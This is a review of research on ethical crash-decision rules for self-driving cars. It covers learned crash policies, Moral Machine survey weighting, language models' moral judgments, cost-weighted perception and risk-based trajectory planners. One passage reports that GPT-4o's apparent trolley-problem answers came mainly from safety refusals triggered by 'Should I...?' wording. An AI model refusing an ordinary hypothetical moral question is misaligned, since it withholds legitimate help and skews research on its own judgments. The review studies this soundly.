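Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to crashes in *The Ethical Decision Head*. Their policy is meant to take over from the ordinary driving software when braking can't prevent a collision. It can keep the car going straight or swerve left or right.

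The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers describing things such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each of the three paths. The numbers match what the CARLA simulator could supply, but the policy did not drive in the simulator.

A codebook gives the correct answer to each scenario under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is swerving left in 100 scenarios, going straight in 60 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer is always to go straight, because the researchers interpret Kant as forbidding steering into one person to save others.

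Separately, two college students or recent students with no training in ethics compared pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. The reward model learned from their choices and supplied most of the total reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}}$$

R_base is a fixed score for basic safety. An optional penalty for breaking either theory's rules is off by default.

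After two million training steps, the utilitarian policy agreed with the codebook in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the policy on the environment's own reward, agreement peaked at 90.3%. The Kantian policy learned to go straight every time. A program that ignored its input could do the same, so Mbrice and colleagues treat this result only as a check that the training worked.

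They conclude that the raters scored self-sacrifice and inaction above steering harm towards someone else, and that the model learned this preference accurately. In their view, it learned how people practise ethics rather than a philosophical definition of it.

### Did the policy learn what people value?

The results fit a more mundane explanation at least as well. The policy trained on human feedback never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of the scenarios. A policy that always swerved left would have scored 50% on the full set, which is higher than the trained policy's score.

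The 42.5% is 17 of the 40 test scenarios. If the test set had the same mix of answers as the full set, the correct action was to go straight or swerve right in about 20 scenarios, and the policy chose correctly in 17 of those. It therefore seems to have minimised casualties quite well when it didn't need to swerve left. It looks more like a utilitarian policy that has lost the ability to swerve left than one that has learned different values.

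A preference for inaction wouldn't explain the pattern, because it should discourage swerving in either direction, and the policy still swerved right. Self-sacrifice could explain it only if swerving left protected the passengers at the pedestrians' expense, but in half of the scenarios, swerving left hit the fewest pedestrians.

Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the raters' choices. Late in training, its scores levelled off while the policy's results on the utilitarian measure kept getting worse. The researchers call this fitting "human preference noise", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the model learned the raters' preferences faithfully. But a real disagreement between the raters and the codebook could produce the same curves. To separate the two explanations, they could have held back some of the raters'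 comparisons and checked whether the reward model predicted them, but they measured the policy against the codebook instead.

The 90.3% is a peak and probably comes from a different measurement than the 42.5%. One pass through 40 scenarios can't produce it, since 36 correct answers make 90% and 37 make 92.5%. It still shows that the policy was able to swerve left, so the problem came in with the human feedback. The cause could be the raters' values, too few comparisons or the way the reward model was trained.

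Even if the policy did learn the raters' values, two people can't represent the public. The researchers list this as a limitation, although their abstract refers to humans in general. Recruiting a wide range of raters takes more effort than collecting more comparisons, which would have been fairly quick. For another driving reward model, *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) gathered 2,000 comparisons from three people in about ten hours, and let them answer "cannot tell".

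### Weighing two theories by survey

In *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Thapa, Griffith and Rathore wrote two reward functions by hand and used people's answers from the Moral Machine only to decide how much each function should count. The utilitarian function subtracts a point for every death. The deontological function, based on following moral rules, subtracts a point for diverting a trolley into someone and nothing for leaving it on course.

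The weights come from a Bradley-Terry model of how often respondents spared the larger group. With only two options, that model reproduces the share of respondents who chose each one, so if 80% spared the larger group, the utilitarian function gets a weight of 0.8.

The policy controls an agent on a grid, and the agent can reach a switch and divert the trolley. Thapa and colleagues tested two ways of combining the functions, both from earlier work by Ecoffet and Lehman. In *Nash voting*, each theory has an equal budget of votes, scaled by its weight. In *variance voting*, each theory's preference counts in proportion to its size by that theory's own standards.

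With one person on the side track, the agent diverted the trolley under both Nash voting and variance voting, except that it did nothing under variance voting when only two people were on the main track. With two people on the side track and three on the main track, it diverted the trolley only under variance voting. Both methods used the same human answers, so the differences in who died came from the voting method.

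A simplified calculation explains the exception. Suppose there is one person on the side track, the main track is equally likely to have two, three, four or five people, and the agent can only divert the trolley or do nothing. Diverting the trolley saves a net one to four lives, so saving just one counts for relatively little under utilitarianism, whereas diverting always breaks the deontological rule to the same degree. For the agent to divert, utilitarianism needs a weight of about 73% when there are two people on the main track, but only 41% when there are five.

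This design uses far more human data than the Ethical Decision Head, and its reward functions are easy to inspect. But it treats everyone who spared the smaller group as objecting to swerving. Many of them probably had other reasons, such as who was crossing legally, because Moral Machine respondents hardly cared whether the car swerved. The policy can't learn those reasons because neither reward function includes them.

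### Asking a language model

Large language models learn from human writing, including writing about right and wrong, so they might be able to judge crash dilemmas without special training. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models closely match average human preferences but exaggerate them, almost always making the same choice where people are divided.

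Takemoto's later study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, covered 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Most judged 10,000 dilemmas, though those that reason at length before answering judged only 5,000. The distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\big(\text{AMCE}_i^{\text{model}}-\text{AMCE}_i^{\text{human}}\big)^2}$$

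Larger models' preferences were closer to people's, but the improvement with size was slow. The distance was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Reasoning before answering also brought models closer to people's preferences, especially small models. A later release date made no difference after Takemoto allowed for size and reasoning, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear.

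### What a match with the average means

A short distance from the human profile is easy to misread. Suppose the profile has two features, age and number, and the human AMCE for each is 0.5. A model that chooses at random has an AMCE of 0 for both. A model that always spares the younger group in age dilemmas and the larger group in number dilemmas has an AMCE of 1 for both. Both models are √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 from the human profile, although the first has no preferences and the second always makes the choice that most people make.

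The closest model is also not necessarily the one that people would agree with most often. An AMCE of 0.5 means that people spare the younger group 75% of the time. A model that always spares the younger group agrees with 75% of their answers. A model that does so in a random 75% of cases has a distance of zero, but agrees with only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. A model can therefore score well by sparing each group as often as people do, even if it does so in different dilemmas.

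Models may also have learned the Moral Machine's results from their training text. Takemoto argues that they can't have memorised the dilemmas because there are too many combinations. That's reasonable, but a model could still favour the young if its training text included articles reporting that people do. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that the models' ratings became less similar to people's, which is a related reason for caution.

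*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* shows how an average can hide differences. It asked GPT-4o Bonnefon's questions in 200 separate sessions per survey. Models had often refused to answer, so it first told GPT-4o that the research was hypothetical.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Say swerving is moral when they are the passenger | 79% | 100% |
| Would buy a car that saves the most lives, riding with family (0–100) | 27 | 66 |
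| Would buy a car that protects its passengers, riding with family (0–100) | 46 | 14 |

GPT-4o sided with the human majority on the moral question but showed none of the disagreement found among people, and its answers about buying a car were the opposite of theirs. A version of GPT-4o trained on economic games to pursue its own interests didn't reproduce the human pattern either. Its score for buying the life-saving car fell to 20 when family were on board, but it gave the protective car zero.

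### Fitting a tree to a model's choices

Nobody can read a language model's priorities from its billions of parameters. Researchers can instead record its choices in many dilemmas and fit a decision tree to them, as they would with human verdicts. The tree is a readable approximation of the model.

In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) did this for models from OpenAI and Mistral. In their dilemmas, a car with failed brakes can hit a barrier and sacrifice its passengers, or carry on and hit pedestrians. Each group has two, four or six people. The researchers also varied each group's share of under-30s, share of women and risk of death, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The four features of each group have three levels and the legality of the crossing has two, so there are 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 combinations. Every model judged them all.

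Mistral Large and GPT-4o Mini saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo almost every time. Moral Machine respondents favoured pedestrians in at most 60% of decisions in any country. Xu and colleagues see the models' choices as an attempt to minimise overall harm by protecting the most vulnerable. But in one combination, six passengers each face a 60% risk and two pedestrians a 40% risk. Two of the models still sacrificed the passengers, which would kill 3.6 people on average, compared with 0.8 if the car hit the pedestrians.

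Only GPT-4 varied its answers enough for a full analysis. According to its tree, it saved the passengers in two kinds of case:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected passenger deaths | More than 2 | More than 3 |
| Expected pedestrian deaths | At most 1 | At most 2.8 |
| Passengers under 30 | More than 25% | More than 25% |

In both cases the tree also depends on how the pedestrians were crossing. Xu and colleagues describe them as law-abiding, which would mean that GPT-4 was more likely to hit people who obeyed the law. Elsewhere they say that the models blamed jaywalkers, so the label is probably reversed.

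The thresholds also look more exact than they are. No scenario had between 2.4 and 3.2 expected pedestrian deaths, and 2.8 is the midpoint of that range. GPT-4's actual threshold might be anywhere within it.

A logistic model of the same choices shows more clearly how much personal characteristics affected GPT-4's decisions. In the earlier example with six passengers and two pedestrians, suppose the pedestrians are jaywalking men aged 30 or over. The published weights imply that GPT-4 would save the passengers 48% of the time if they were also men aged 30 or over, and 96% of the time if they were all female and under 30. When given the option, almost everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted cars to ignore people's sex.

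The tree describes what GPT-4 chose in these dilemmas. Xu and colleagues suggest that it also reflects the sequence of steps in a model's reasoning, but it can't show that, because the fitting procedure turns any set of choices into a sequence of questions, even choices that came from an additive score.

Working out how a model makes its choices is harder, even when the model is small. Goel and colleagues found that 45 of the 256 units in one layer of their network compare the total value of the two groups. Switching these units off only lowered the network's agreement with the simple sum of character values from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of the comparison must happen elsewhere or be duplicated there.

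### Models released in 2026

Tests of newer models have mostly used broader sets of moral questions that include few crash dilemmas. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim compared language models with people on the trolley problem and similar cases. Roth reports in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human answers. GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers even when told to decide on deontological grounds.

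Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios, one of them about a self-driving car. All five models reached the same verdict on 79 scenarios. Agreement on the other 21 was near chance, but Madur had selected those because the models disagreed on them. Letting the models reason before answering changed 1% to 9% of their verdicts.

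Models can agree on moral questions that divide people, so agreement between models is not a sign that people agree. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models and 25 people which of two individuals was morally better. In each of five comparisons that divided the people, all ten models favoured the same individual. Newer models also don't always agree with people more than older ones do. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with people on 9 of 20 everyday scenarios and the older GPT-4o Mini on 13, though 20 scenarios are too few to rank them.

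The wording of the question can matter as much as the model. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o's apparent reluctance to divert the trolley when asked "Should I...?" came mainly from safety refusals triggered by that wording. When the prompt asked whether diverting it was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models in the study gave utilitarian answers. Images can also impair models' moral reasoning, according to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), so results from written dilemmas may not hold for a model that uses images from a car's cameras.

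These models are too slow to decide anything during a crash. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) timed their responses to drivers' spoken commands, and GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in that time. Between one and two seconds went on speech recognition, which a crash decision wouldn't need, but the rest is still well over the 0.45 seconds that Ibrahim and colleagues allowed at 15 metres.

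A language model could more plausibly judge pairs of manoeuvres in advance, in place of human raters. That would solve the shortage of comparisons, but the reward model would then learn the language model's preferences, which would include favouring young women if GPT-4 were the judge.

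## How do the rules handle uncertainty and degrees of harm?

Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die in each lane. A car's software can only estimate what an object is, how likely the car is to hit it and how badly a collision would hurt someone. A rule based on the visitors' answers therefore needs a way to weigh probabilities, starting with the probability that the object ahead is a person.

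### Which mistake is worse?

A neural network that interprets camera images assigns a probability to each category it can recognise, and the software usually picks the most probable one. *What should AI see?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2023) points out that this rule contains a moral judgement, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Mistaking a person for empty road can kill someone, while the opposite mistake causes a needless emergency stop.

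The alternative is to give each type of mistake a *confusion cost*, a number stating how bad it is for the car to mistake one kind of object for another. The software then picks the category k with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{k} \sum_{y} c(k,y)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the object in image x belongs to category y, and c(k, y) is the penalty for classifying it as k when it is really y. The penalty for a correct answer is zero.

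In an example from Chan and colleagues, a patch of the image has a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog. The penalty is 2 for overlooking a dog and 1 for seeing a dog that isn't there.

| Label chosen | Cost if it is street (60%) | Cost if it is a dog (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The software chooses "dog", although "street" is more probable, because it treats overlooking a dog as twice as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, it chooses "dog" whenever the probability of a dog is above one third. If overlooking a dog were treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would drop to 10%. A low enough threshold would catch every dog, but the car would repeatedly brake for no reason.

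Chan and colleagues asked the public to set how heavily each recognition error should count. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people made 5,045 proposals in an online survey. Each question highlighted something in a photograph of a European street, such as a pedestrian, and asked how bad it would be to mistake it for each of five other categories. The scale rose in powers of ten, from 1 (as bad as mistaking a car for a bus) to 1,000,000 (fatal). The survey randomly assigned participants to answer as a passenger in the car or as someone outside it.

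These are the average costs for the two mistakes that matter most for pedestrians:

| Group | Person taken for road | Road taken for person |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 55,000 | 5,200 |
| People outside the car | 324,000 | 10,700 |
| Men | 40,000 | 5,400 |
| Women | 447,000 | 13,800 |

People who imagined being outside the car rated overlooking a person about six times as bad as passengers did, and women rated it about eleven times as bad as men did. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

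One would expect the costs set by women and by people outside the car to make the software better at finding pedestrians. Chan and colleagues tested this with an existing network on 500 street photographs, counting the people it missed within the car's braking distance:

| Costs set by | Missed within 46.5 m (braking from 50 km/h) | Missed within 20.6 m (braking from 30 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 534 | 77 |
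| Men | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 599 | 81 |
| People outside the car | 607 | 82 |
| Standard rule | 745 | 90 |

Using any group's costs gave better results than the standard rule, and the drawback was modest. With the passengers' costs, the share of pixels labelled "person" that really showed a person fell from 88.2% to 85.0%. But the rule missed more people when it used costs from the groups that cared most about overlooking people than when it used the other groups' costs.

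Chan and colleagues note that only the relative sizes of the costs matter, and that these groups also gave higher costs to false alarms. The published averages suggest that this affected the choice between "person" and "vehicle". People outside the car rated mistaking a vehicle for a person as more than twice as bad as the reverse. When the software chooses between those two labels using their costs, it picks "person" only at a probability of about 70%, compared with 50% using the passengers' costs. The test may make these costs look more dangerous than they are, because it counts a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle as missed, although a car would presumably try to avoid hitting either one.

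Participants set each cost separately and never saw what effect the costs would have together. On average they rated the survey challenging, and several complained that they couldn't make sense of the scale. Chan and colleagues don't recommend using the numbers in a car. The photograph categories also didn't include animals, so the survey didn't measure how bad people think it is to overlook a dog.

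Choosing one label also discards information. Once the software outputs "dog", the planner no longer has the 40% figure. If the planner received the probabilities, it could combine them with the chance of a collision and the likely injuries.

### Ten per cent against fifty

Suppose the brakes in the running example still work a little, so a collision may not kill anyone. Steering into lane B now has a 10% chance of killing the child, and steering into lane A has a 50% chance of killing both elderly people. A respondent has already said that the car should spare the child when the deaths are certain. What should the car do now?

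In *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, Lazar and Klein (2018) raise almost the same case, with one pensioner instead of two. They argue that the Moral Machine can't settle it, because its results show which death people would rather avoid but not how much worse they think that death is.

Suppose each elderly person's death counts as 1 and the child's death counts as v, where v reflects both the child's age and the green light. The expected harm is 0.1v in lane B and 0.5 × 2 = 1 in lane A, so the car should steer towards the child if v is below 10 and towards the pair if v is above 10. But the respondent's answer to the original dilemma shows only that v is greater than 2. Someone who counts the child as three elderly people and someone who counts the child as twenty would give the same survey answer, but the car would have to make opposite decisions to follow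 their preferences.

A lexicographic order that ranks children first makes v infinite, so the car would hit the pair to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to the child. Logistic weights can't supply v either, because they reflect how consistently people choose rather than how much worse they think one death is than another.

Researchers could measure v by asking about risks directly, varying the risk to the child until the respondent no longer minded which lane the car took. If that happened at 10% against 50%, v would be 10. The method assumes that people see a 10% chance of death as a tenth as bad as certain death, which may not be true.

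### Claims, valences and speed

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presents one way to bring harm into a ranking, *Ethical Valence Theory*, which is designed for unavoidable collisions. Under this theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each road user also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person first. The paper's sample ranking, based partly on the Moral Machine, runs from child pedestrians at the top to pedestrians over 65, child passengers, elderly passengers, other pedestrians and finally other passengers.

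The car calculates the expected harm to each person k from each action a:

$$h_{\text{exp}}^{k}(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\; c_k\, \Delta v_k(s')$$

The sum covers the situations s′ that the action might lead to. Δv is how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed, and c reflects how vulnerable the person is. In the paper's simulation, most manoeuvres go as planned 80% of the time and otherwise put the car on a neighbouring path.

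A *moral profile* then combines rank and harm. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the highest-ranked person unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", the car protects its passengers unless this puts a higher-ranked person at severe risk. A risk is severe if the change in speed exceeds a threshold, which is 6.9 m/s for a pedestrian and 7.8 m/s for someone in a head-on crash. For vehicle crashes, the thresholds typically correspond to a 10% chance of serious injury.

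Evans and colleagues simulated a car carrying a child and two adults. It can hit a child pedestrian, an oncoming car or a wall.

| Moral profile | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the altruistic car runs over the child because sparing the child would put the passengers at severe risk. The egoistic car drives into the wall because the child would otherwise be at severe risk. Each profile favours the people its name suggests only when the injuries are likely to be mild, so a buyer who chose a profile by its name might get the opposite of what they wanted in a serious crash.

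The theory uses probabilities, but it does not weigh a small risk to one person against a large risk to another. In the running example, the child ranks first and the elderly pair second, and hitting a pedestrian does little harm to passengers. By the definition of risk-averse altruism, the car should minimise the expected harm to the child. It would steer into the pair if the child faced a 10% risk and the pair a 50% risk, and even if the child's risk were 1% and the pair were certain to die. Evans and colleagues rule out adding up different people's claims because they think moral reasons concern individuals.

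The paper presents the ranking only as an illustration and acknowledges that German ethical guidelines forbid distinctions by age. Age could also affect the decision in two opposing ways. Elderly people are more easily injured, which strengthens their claim, but a public preference for saving the young would lower their valence.

### The Munich planner

A planner built at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) does weigh people's risks against one another, and it ignores age and sex. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the risk to a road user as

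$$R = p \cdot H$$

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. To get p, a neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go. H comes from logistic curves fitted to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. Harm increases with the change in speed that a collision would cause:

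$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\sqrt{v_A^2+v_B^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha}$$

The formula uses the masses and speeds of the two parties and the angle α between them. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. The collision is therefore far more harmful to the pedestrian.

At every step the software generates many possible trajectories and works out the risk that each one poses to each road user. Five principles determine its choice:

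- **Maximum acceptable risk:** the car may not take a trajectory above a set risk limit if a safer valid one exists. It might have to stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking, for example.
- **Bayes:** the average risk across all road users should be low.
- **Equality:** the differences between people's risks should be small.
- **Maximin:** the worst harm that could happen should be as small as possible, however unlikely it is.
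- **Responsibility:** a person's risk counts for less if that person created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

The first principle works as a filter. The other four make up a weighted cost, in which responsibility is a discount on the Bayes term:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

If a trajectory passes the filter, the software also considers comfort and progress towards the destination. If none does, only the risk cost counts.

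In this version of the running example, the child faces a 10% risk and each of the elderly people faces a 50% risk. The car is empty, death counts as a harm of 1, and all the weights are equal.

| | Steer into lane A (elderly pair) | Steer into lane B (child) |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Worst possible harm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total before responsibility | 1.67 | 1.10 |

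The car steers towards the child. It would do so even if the pair were almost entirely to blame for crossing on red, because the responsibility discount would remove only their average risk of 0.33, leaving 1.33.

When the deaths are certain, the totals are 2.33 for lane A and 2.00 for lane B. The rule would then spare the child only if the discount were more than half of the pair's average risk. The decision in the original dilemma therefore depends on how much responsibility a traffic violation should carry, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave open.

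The maximin term can also have strange effects because it ignores probability. Suppose there are two road users and only one is in danger. One trajectory has a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 1, and the other has a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.4. The second carries four times the risk, but with equal weights the planner chooses it, provided both trajectories are within the risk limit. Some people might want the worst case to count this much and others would call it a mistake, but a survey that described only deaths that were certain to happen could not show which view most people hold.

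Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks for each group under the ethical and selfish planners. The car's own risk was similar under both, but the risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical planner. This suggests that a car could protect others while adding little risk for its passengers. But the planner itself calculates these risks and tries to reduce them, so they should be expected to fall. The simulated accidents are a more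 independent test, and there the total harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

The calculation also relies on the car's view of the road. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) tested a planner that could switch between road users' perspectives, and found that the risks generally differed from one perspective to another. A manoeuvre that looks safe from the car may look dangerous to a cyclist who can't predict it. TUM (2023) planned to test the Munich software on public roads with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

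Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the weights and the risk limit, and they propose user studies as the next step. Researchers would have to ask participants in these studies about risks.

### What people want when the outcome is uncertain

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people. Participants considered a scenario in which a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or brake while swerving and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The risk to the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the risk to the bystander was either 50% or unknown.

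If people only wanted to minimise expected harm, they would stay in the lane when doing so carried a 20% risk of a collision, be indifferent at 50% and swerve at 80%. *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release about the research, reports that nobody wanted to swerve at 20%, and that people still found staying more acceptable at 50%. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, about 70% of people preferred to stay. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021) reports that participants then wanted an automated car to stay in its lane even at 80%, but did not hold a human driver to the same standard.

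In the second experiment, participants also learned what had happened. About 40% preferred swerving when the car had swerved without hitting anyone, but fewer than 20% did when it had swerved and hit someone. When the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to their judgements. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimise expected harm.

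Moral Machine respondents, by contrast, hardly cared whether the car swerved. The two results may be compatible. The Moral Machine's cars had no brakes, so staying on course did nothing to reduce the danger. Meder's scenarios also put one person at risk on each side, with no other difference between the options, so a weak preference for staying could decide the choice. Those scenarios don't show how many extra lives people would give up to keep the car in its lane. In Faulhaber's driving experiment, most people mounted the pavement and hit one person to avoid hitting two or more.

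Krügel's dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), describes studies with Matthias Uhl that varied numbers and probabilities together. In the first two, a trolley was heading for five people, and diverting it would certainly kill one other person. When the five were certain to die, 92% of participants wanted to divert the trolley, and 91% did when the five had a 1% chance of escape. Support fell gradually as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and then 80%, at which point it was 49%.

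Krügel stresses that even when the risk to the five had dropped to 20%, there was still no clear majority for letting the trolley continue. Participants split almost evenly, which is roughly what one would expect if they were counting expected deaths. Five people with a 20% risk make one expected death, the same as killing the one person for certain. But not everyone can have been counting this way, because support for sacrificing the one person fell gradually instead of staying near 90% until the two sides were equal.

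A third study used a road scenario in which a self-driving car had to pass either five road workers or one. The risk to the single worker was always 1%, and the risk to the five ranged from 1% down to 0.2%. The answers were nearly the same as in the trolley studies, although every probability was about a hundred times smaller.

Krügel and Uhl (2022) studied ordinary driving. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move it sideways in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to a vehicle made a collision with that vehicle more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The total probability of a collision was lowest in the middle.

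On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle carrying more people. When one vehicle had a single occupant, each extra passenger in the other shifted the car by about two steps. The shift was similar whether the self-driving car was empty or participants imagined riding in it, so they were willing to accept a slightly higher risk themselves to make a severe crash less likely. Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant. This difference was statistically significant when the car on the other side held four or five people, but only marginally so when it held one.

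Krügel and Uhl suggest that Bonnefon's social dilemma may be weaker when people think about risks instead of certain deaths. Their evidence doesn't really test this, because they asked where the car should drive, whereas the dilemma appeared when Bonnefon asked which car people would buy. Krügel and Uhl also excluded everyone who failed either of two comprehension questions, which removed more than half of the 4,104 people who started, so the remaining sample may be better at reasoning about probability than the German public.

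### Statistical trolley problems

A choice of lane position can resemble a trolley problem even though a crash is very unlikely on any one trip. Suppose a fleet of cars passes cyclists 100 million times a year with other cars coming the other way. These are invented numbers:

| | Risk to the cyclist per pass | Risk to someone in the oncoming car per pass | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive closer to the cyclist | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 3 cyclists, 1 car occupant |
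| Drive closer to the oncoming car | 1 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 1 cyclist, 3 car occupants |

No single pass looks like a dilemma, but over a year, four people can be expected to die under either setting, and the choice of setting affects whether most of them are cyclists or car occupants. This is a *statistical trolley problem*, an idea Krügel and Uhl take from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. It avoids the objections that Davnall and Himmelreich raised against ordinary trolley cases, because the car is fully under control and has no emergency to brake for. If every available position in the lane carries some risk of a collision, a crash-response rule applies throughout the trip, not only in emergencies.

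Survey answers about certain deaths apply to small risks only if people judge many small risks the same way as one certain death. Krügel's road-worker study provides some evidence that they do, at least when the options differ in the number of people at risk. But most of the Moral Machine's other features, such as age, sex and status, are of little use for setting lane position, because the same setting applies to all cyclists and car occupants. The closest feature is the choice between pedestrians and passengers, and respondents in many countries were almost evenly divided on it.

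## What morally relevant detail is lost?

A crash-response rule works from a list of features, such as the number of people in each lane and the colour of their signal. Two situations with the same list must lead to the same decision, however much they differ in other ways. Critics of the Moral Machine, and of the rules that researchers have built from it, argue that this discards details that should change the decision.

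### How much can any rule match?

Part of the criticism is simple arithmetic. Suppose that 100 people each judge a case that fits the running example's table, with two elderly people on red in lane A and one child on green in lane B. Seventy would spare the child and 30 would spare the pair. A rule that uses only the table must give one answer to all 100 cases, so it can match at most 70 of the judgements. This limit applies equally to a tree, a weighted score and a neural network. Across all groups of cases with identical features, the best possible agreement is

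$$\sum_{g} P(g)\,\max(p_g,\;1-p_g)$$

where P(g) is the share of cases in group g and p_g is the share of people in that group who choose the first option.

Lost information is only one possible cause of a 70–30 split. Suppose 50 of 100 respondents judged a case in which the pair ignored a working signal, and 48 of them spared the child. The other 50 judged a case in which the signal was stuck on red, and only 22 of them spared the child. If the software recorded whether the signal worked, a rule could match 76 judgements (48 + 28) instead of 70. The remaining 24 come from people who disagree with the majority about the same case, so more detail about the road would not help match them.

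Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, measured how many of 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians a rule could match using only the Moral Machine's features. Predicting the most common answer to each dilemma matched 80.4% of the decisions, and no such rule could match more. The limit is probably lower for new respondents, because the researchers tested the predictions on the same answers they had used to make them.

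The other 19.6% is mostly disagreement between people, since everyone who judged a given dilemma saw the same characters and signals. The figure can't measure how much the Moral Machine itself left out, because its respondents never learned about details such as faulty signals.

Decision trees usually merge cases further. Each yes-or-no question splits a branch in two, so a tree that asks at most d questions about any one case has at most 2^d endpoints. The running example's three features give 900 combinations, and to keep them all apart a tree would need to ask at least ten questions about some cases, because 2⁹ is only 512. A limit on the total number of questions in the tree allows far fewer endpoints, because each new question replaces one endpoint with two, adding only one. Bendel's suggested maximum of 20 questions therefore sorts every possible situation into at most 21 groups.

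Discarding a detail does harm only if the detail should have changed the decision, and some rules discard details on purpose. Most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore sex, and a rule that does so has to treat cases that differ only in sex as the same. Such a rule may match fewer answers from a survey that forced people to choose, but be closer to what they want.

### Four changes to the running example

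A rule can miss a detail because nobody recorded it. Suppose the car's passenger is the mother of the child in lane B. The table stays the same, and none of the crash-response rules described so far accounts for family ties. Many people think that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, but it is less clear that a car should favor its passenger's child.

Information can also be lost when every feature is recorded. Some additive scores sum the values of the people in a lane and subtract a fixed penalty if the lane is crossing on red. If the signals are swapped, so that the child crosses on red and the elderly pair on green, adding one adult to each lane doesn't change such a score's prediction, because the two adults cancel out. But a respondent might reason that a small child alone doesn't understand the signal, while an adult leading a child across on red should know better.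 This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Like Gros's formula, the score doesn't capture it.

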